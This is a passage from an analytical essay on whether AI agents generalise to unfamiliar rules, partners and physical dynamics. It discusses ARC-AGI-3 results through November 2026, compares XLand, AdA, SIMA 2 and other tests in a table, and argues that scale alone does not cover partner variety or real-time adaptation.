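The most direct recent evidence on unfamiliar rules comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games in which players get no instructions and must work out what the actions do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people could solve all of the environments, while the leading AI models at the time scored under 1%.

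In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

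Models can therefore now work out many unfamiliar rules within a game, which they could hardly do eight months earlier. Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, which suggests that scores also depend heavily on the test setup, so each one measures the model and setup together.

Outsiders do not know everything these models trained on, so they cannot tell how much of the rise came from practice on similar puzzles. If the models had such practice, the test would be closer to new levels from a familiar generator than to an entirely new kind of environment. The scores would still be meaningful, because solving a new puzzle requires more than memory.

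### How far the scale argument goes

The tests of these agents covered different parts of the problem:

| Agent or test | States | Observations | Dynamics | Co-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | New worlds | Lighting | Fixed | Inactive, random and trained agents |
| AdA | New worlds | Little change | New production rules | Copies or a random player |
| Liu and colleagues | New positions and objects | New tables, textures and noise | Fixed | None |
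| SIMA 2 | New games | New graphics and menus | New game rules | Not tested separately |
| ARC-AGI-3 | New puzzles | New images | New rules | None |

The best argument for scale is that the gaps in this table come from the choice of tasks, since a designer could add slippery floors or a varied population of partners to a generator like XLand's. But training would still need the separate methods, because randomising friction is domain randomisation, and someone would still have to produce partners with different conventions.

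The number of tasks can also be a misleading measure of their variety. AdA's 25 billion tasks combine 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, but the player moves the same way in all of them. Another billion tasks of this kind would not teach the agent to walk on ice, where movement works differently. A network may come to depend on anything that stays constant in training, as Beukman and colleagues found with irrelevant inputs.

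Success with new rules is also weak evidence of success with new partners. An agent can test a fixed rule by trying an action and seeing what happens, but a partner may change its behaviour in response to the test, like the driver in the corridor who switches after every mistake. And in the passage game, an agent cannot work out from the rules which side a stranger will take.

Robots that adapt in the physical world also face time pressure and the risk of damage. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, so the game does not advance while the model reasons, and AdA's world resets after each trial. The robot that used Rapid Motor Adaptation had to choose an action 100 times a second. If it had to fall several times to learn that the ground was slippery, it might break before it could adapt.
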